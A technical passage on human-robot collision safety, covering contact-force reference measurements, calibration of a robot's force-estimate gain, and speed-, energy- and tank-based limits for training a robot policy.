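To choose $g_{\min}$, the designer needs to know the true force of some contacts. Rathmair, Haspl and Hofbaur (2021), in *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems*, noted that there was no uniform procedure for measuring contact force and proposed that laboratories compare their results. ISO (2023) then published such a procedure, ISO/PAS 5672, *Test methods for measuring forces and pressures in human-robot contacts*.

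For a reference measurement, the robot strikes an instrument instead of a person. DGUV describes one from its research institute that uses springs and deformable plastic plates to imitate how a body region compresses under load. The instrument records the total force and the distribution of pressure over the contact surface, so the results can be compared with both force and pressure limits.

The ISO specification covers the design and calibration of the instrument, the preparation and execution of the test, the analysis and the report. It has separate methods for crushing and for impact. In an impact test, the measuring unit can move when struck, or the operator can fix it in place and convert the result. In the two-mass model of an impact, the conversion is

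$$F_{\text{free}} = F_{\text{fixed}}\sqrt{\frac{m_H}{m_R + m_H}},$$

where $m_R$ and $m_H$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. For the blow to the chest, a fixed instrument would measure about 420 N, which converts to 400 N. For a free hand, the same conversion reduces 730 N to about 260 N, so it depends much more on having the right masses.

The COVR project also has separate test protocols for body parts that can move freely (*Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object*, 2021) and for trapped ones (*Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)*). Both require an instrument that imitates the body and records the highest pressure.

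Reference instruments also have limits. The instrument used in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* measures forces from 20 to 500 N, with an error of up to 3 N. It takes 1,000 readings per second and starts recording only when the force reaches 20 N. Its range covers the 400 N blow to the chest but not the 530 N blow to the face. According to DGUV, peak force readings from different manufacturers' instruments typically differ by 5 to 10 percent. At 400 N, a 10 percent error is 40 N, which is a third of the blow's hinge cost.

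The specification does not cover friction, shear, or consumer and medical robots, although ISO allows testers to use the methods for such robots where appropriate. A designer of a home robot can therefore use the procedure, but must still decide which forces are acceptable for the people in the home.

### From paired readings to a correction

To measure the error of the robot's force estimate, the operator drives the robot into the instrument at several speeds while the training program's force estimation is running. Each impact produces one peak from the robot and one from the instrument, and the operator fits a line through these pairs. The slope is the gain $g$, the intercept is a constant offset, and the scatter around the line gives the noise $\sigma$. The instrument's springs have to match the body region because they determine how long the impact lasts, and the observer's gain depends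 on that duration.

The missed-contact rate is the share of contacts on the instrument that the robot does not detect. If the robot detects all 60 impacts in a test, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering this bound to 1 percent takes about 300 impacts without a miss.

The operator also has to test different postures. Suppose a robot strikes the instrument with 400 N in each of two postures, and the designer corrects both readings with the average gain of 0.625.

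| Posture | Robot's reading (N) | Gain | Corrected force (N) | Corrected hinge cost (N) | True hinge cost (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent arm | 300 | 0.75 | 480 | 200 | 120 |
| Stretched arm | 200 | 0.50 | 320 | 40 | 120 |

The average corrected cost is exactly right, but the cost assigned to the blow with the stretched arm is a fifth of that assigned to the blow with the bent arm. Training would therefore favor the stretched arm, and the average correction would soon be too small. Using a separate gain for each posture removes this advantage. The designer can also use the lower gain for both postures, but this makes the cost for the bent arm too high.

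These tests don't measure errors in the body-region label. Touching the labeled regions of a mannequin while the robot blocks the camera would provide the error rates for a confusion-matrix correction.

### Published comparisons

*Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026) concludes that joint friction and effects missing from the model prevent a conventional momentum observer from reliably replacing a force sensor. The researchers mounted an optical force sensor at the end of a seven-joint arm to collect data for a learned observer and to check its estimates.

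In *Collision Detection and Contact Point Estimation Using Virtual Joint Torque Sensing*, Zurlo, Heitmann and colleagues (2023) drove a LARA 5 arm, which estimates external torque from motor current, into a reference instrument at 0.1 to 0.3 m/s. The measured forces stayed within the limits for the hand, but the paper does not compare them with the robot's own force estimates, which is necessary to test those estimates for impacts. In a separate test, the researchers pressed on the arm and estimated the force in two ways, but did not measure the true force.

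*Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* compares measured impact forces with estimates based on the robot's speed and mass instead of a force signal. A UR10e arm struck a fixed instrument 60 times at 0.4 m/s. The estimated force was 175 N using the arm's effective mass in its current posture and 210 N using a simpler mass rule. The instrument measured 98 N on average, or about 117 N after correction for the foam on top of it.

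The paper calls both estimates conservative, which is true on average, but the corrected forces have a standard deviation of 53 N. If they are normally distributed, about one impact in seven exceeds 175 N. Some of this spread comes from off-center hits and variation in when the robot stopped.

The evidence for free impacts is weaker. The researchers had the arm strike a hanging bucket and calculated the average contact force from its swing. At 0.6 m/s, they calculated 198 N for a 20 ms contact or 132 N for a 30 ms contact, compared with an estimate of 280 N from the robot's sensors. If the force followed a half-sine pulse, its peak would be $\pi/2$ times the average, or about 311 and 207 N respectively. The estimate would then be conservative for the 30 ms contact but not for the 20 ms one.

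The study also shows that excessive caution slows the robot down. It needed 14.5 s for its task at 0.6 m/s when it stopped at every touch, but 8 s when it stopped only for estimated forces above the limit.

None of these studies reports the gain of a momentum observer for a hard, brief blow, so the 61 percent in the running example is still based on the filter equation.

### Repeating the measurement during training

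A single set of measurements is not enough for a policy that keeps changing its postures and speeds. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) reports 934 measurements with two robot arms moving down onto a fixed instrument. The impact force varied by more than 100 percent within the workspace, and fell with height and with distance from the base. Changing one robot's safety setting changed the force by about 5 percent.

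Svarny and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the force from speed, distance and height, using only 27 combinations of position and speed for each robot. Its largest underestimate was 3.7 percent on one arm and 9.3 percent on the other. They suggest adding 10 percent to every prediction, which just about covers both. A designer could map the gain $g$ in the same way. The researchers don't expect their equations to carry over to other robots, contact points or directions of movement, and a policy can change the contact point and direction during training.

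Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to test each contact position, including the search for an acceptable speed. For three positions and two body parts, they estimate 5.22 hours, and someone has to repeat the tests after every change to the robot's workplace. Measuring only the gain would take less time because it requires no search, but setup alone took half an hour per position.

A designer can't do this after every policy update, but can pause training at intervals and replay some of the latest policy's contacts against the instrument. A random sample estimates the current average gain. The designer should also add contacts from postures that have recently become more common, because training may be favoring them for their low readings. If the gain has fallen below $g_{\min}$, the costs since the previous test may have been too low, and the designer has to correct the stored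 data or train again from the earlier policy.

### Charging for speed before contact

A speed-based cost avoids the force reading altogether. In the two-mass model, the peak force is $v\sqrt{\mu k}$, where $v$ is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, $\mu$ is their reduced mass and $k$ is the tissue's stiffness. Setting this force equal to the limit $F_{\max}$ gives the highest acceptable speed:

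$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

For the arm in the running example and a free chest, this gives $280/\sqrt{3.64 \times 25{,}000} \approx 0.93$ m/s. The program can convert the excess speed into newtons:

$$c_{\text{speed}} = \sqrt{\mu k}\,\max(0,\; v - v_{\max}).$$

At 1.33 m/s the cost is about 120 N, the same as the true hinge cost. The robot calculates its speed from the joint angles, and the speed changes little in the last few milliseconds before contact. The program therefore avoids the filtering, saturation and missed peaks that make a force reading too low.

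If the program penalizes the robot only after detecting a contact, missed contacts go unpenalized. It can instead penalize the robot whenever it is close to a person and moving too fast toward them. This requires no contact detection, but it also penalizes fast movements that would have stopped in time.

A speed-based cost also does not penalize sustained presses. An arm that pins someone against a wall with 200 N has a speed of zero, so its cost is zero. Joint torques work better here because the observer's estimate has time to converge. A designer can combine a speed cost for impacts with a force cost for presses.

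### Errors in the speed limit

The speed limit depends on the body region, the tissue's stiffness, and the effective masses of the arm and the body region. If the program misclassifies a face as a chest, it allows 0.93 m/s instead of 0.16 m/s, which would produce about 370 N on the face. If the program correctly identifies a chest but the arm's effective mass is 5 kg instead of 4 kg, the force at 0.93 m/s is 310 N, which is 30 N above the limit. If the mass is correct but the chest's stiffness is 35 N/mm instead of 25 N/mm, the force is 331 N. The limit applies to the relative speed, so if someone walks toward the robot at 0.5 m/s, the arm itself may move at only 0.43 m/s.

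The robot's effective mass is hard to get right because it depends on posture and direction. For contact along a unit vector $u$, Zanella and colleagues give it as

$$m_u = \frac{1}{u^{T} J M^{-1} J^{T} u},$$

where $M$ is the arm's inertia matrix and $J$ relates joint velocities to the velocity of the contact point. The fixed value from the rule in ISO/TS 15066 is too high in many postures, which slows the robot unnecessarily, but too low in others, which allows unsafe speeds. A wrong payload or inertia model can also make the more detailed formula unsafe.

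Clamped body parts reveal a more serious problem. The specification halves the force limit for sustained contact but keeps the body part's ordinary mass in the formula. With the infinite mass that Zanella and colleagues use for a trapped body part, the speed limit becomes

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{m_R k}}.$$

For the 4 kg arm and the hand's sustained limit of 140 N, this gives 0.26 m/s. With the hand's ordinary mass of 0.6 kg, the formula gives 0.71 m/s, but at that speed the force on a trapped hand would reach about 390 N, almost three times the limit. The correction is smallest for the legs, because the specification already uses the whole body's mass for them.

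Zanella and colleagues calculated how much these assumptions lower the speed limit for a Franka Emika arm without a tool. They averaged the limit over many postures and contact directions. The table shows how much of that speed remains under more cautious assumptions.

| Body region | Average limit for free contact (m/s) | With the standard's robot mass | With possible clamping | With both | With both and the face limit everywhere |
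|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.217 | 70% | 85% | 47% | 46% |
| Neck | 1.615 | 84% | 32% | 18% | 6% |
| Chest | 1.546 | 57% | 49% | 27% | 6% |
| Hands and fingers | 2.209 | 90% | 26% | 14% | 5% |

Knowing the body region, the posture and whether the person can recoil allows an arm to move more than ten times as fast near most of the body. Without this information, the arm has to move at the slower speed or risk exceeding the limits.

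Zanella and colleagues also suggest that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² would double the permitted speed. This treats the permitted force as the pressure limit multiplied by the area. But a separate force limit also applies, so on the breastbone a larger area raises the permitted speed only up to about 1.2 cm².

Researchers disagree about whether the speed limit is too cautious because ISO/TS 15066 assumes a collision without rebound. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, list this assumption among the reasons robots move unnecessarily slowly. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula does not depend on this assumption, because the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before any rebound. Their argument is convincing for an ideal spring, but energy lost while the tissue compresses would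 change the peak.

### Energy limits

A designer can express the same limit as kinetic energy. Chest tissue stores $280^2/(2 \times 25{,}000) \approx 1.57$ J at the transient force limit. The arm may carry slightly more, about 1.72 J, because a free chest also moves. The blow at 1.33 m/s carries 3.54 J. An energy cost grows with the square of the speed, so it penalizes hard blows more heavily than a speed cost does.

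Some controllers limit the robot's energy to what the tissue alone can store. Zanella and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming the body part is clamped. This assumption makes little difference for the chest, but for a free hand it reduces the 4 kg arm's speed limit from 1.42 to 0.51 m/s.

An energy tank enforces such a limit directly instead of teaching it through a cost. It is a running account of how much energy the controller may still give the robot. Speeding up the arm draws energy from the tank, and slowing it down returns energy. If $H$ is the robot's kinetic energy and $T$ is the energy in the tank, their sum stays constant during free motion. The controller keeps $T$ above a small minimum $\epsilon$, so

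$$H(t) \le H(0) + T(0) - \epsilon.$$

For an arm that starts at rest, setting the tank's initial energy $T(0)$ to 1.72 J above its minimum keeps the arm's kinetic energy at or below 1.72 J. If the policy outputs a force that would take the tank below its minimum, Benzi and colleagues' controller scales the force down without changing its direction. It also adds damping if a person's push would take the robot above its energy limit.

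The limit changes with the nearest body part, so the controller still needs to track the person. It does not need the arm's inertia matrix, which removes one source of error. Benzi and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

An energy tank limits the energy of a blow even if the learned policy has a faulty contact cost. But it does not guarantee a safe force in a sustained press, because an arm at rest transfers no energy however hard it pushes. Zanella and colleagues also recommend limiting power, because a robot can release its permitted energy in a sudden burst.
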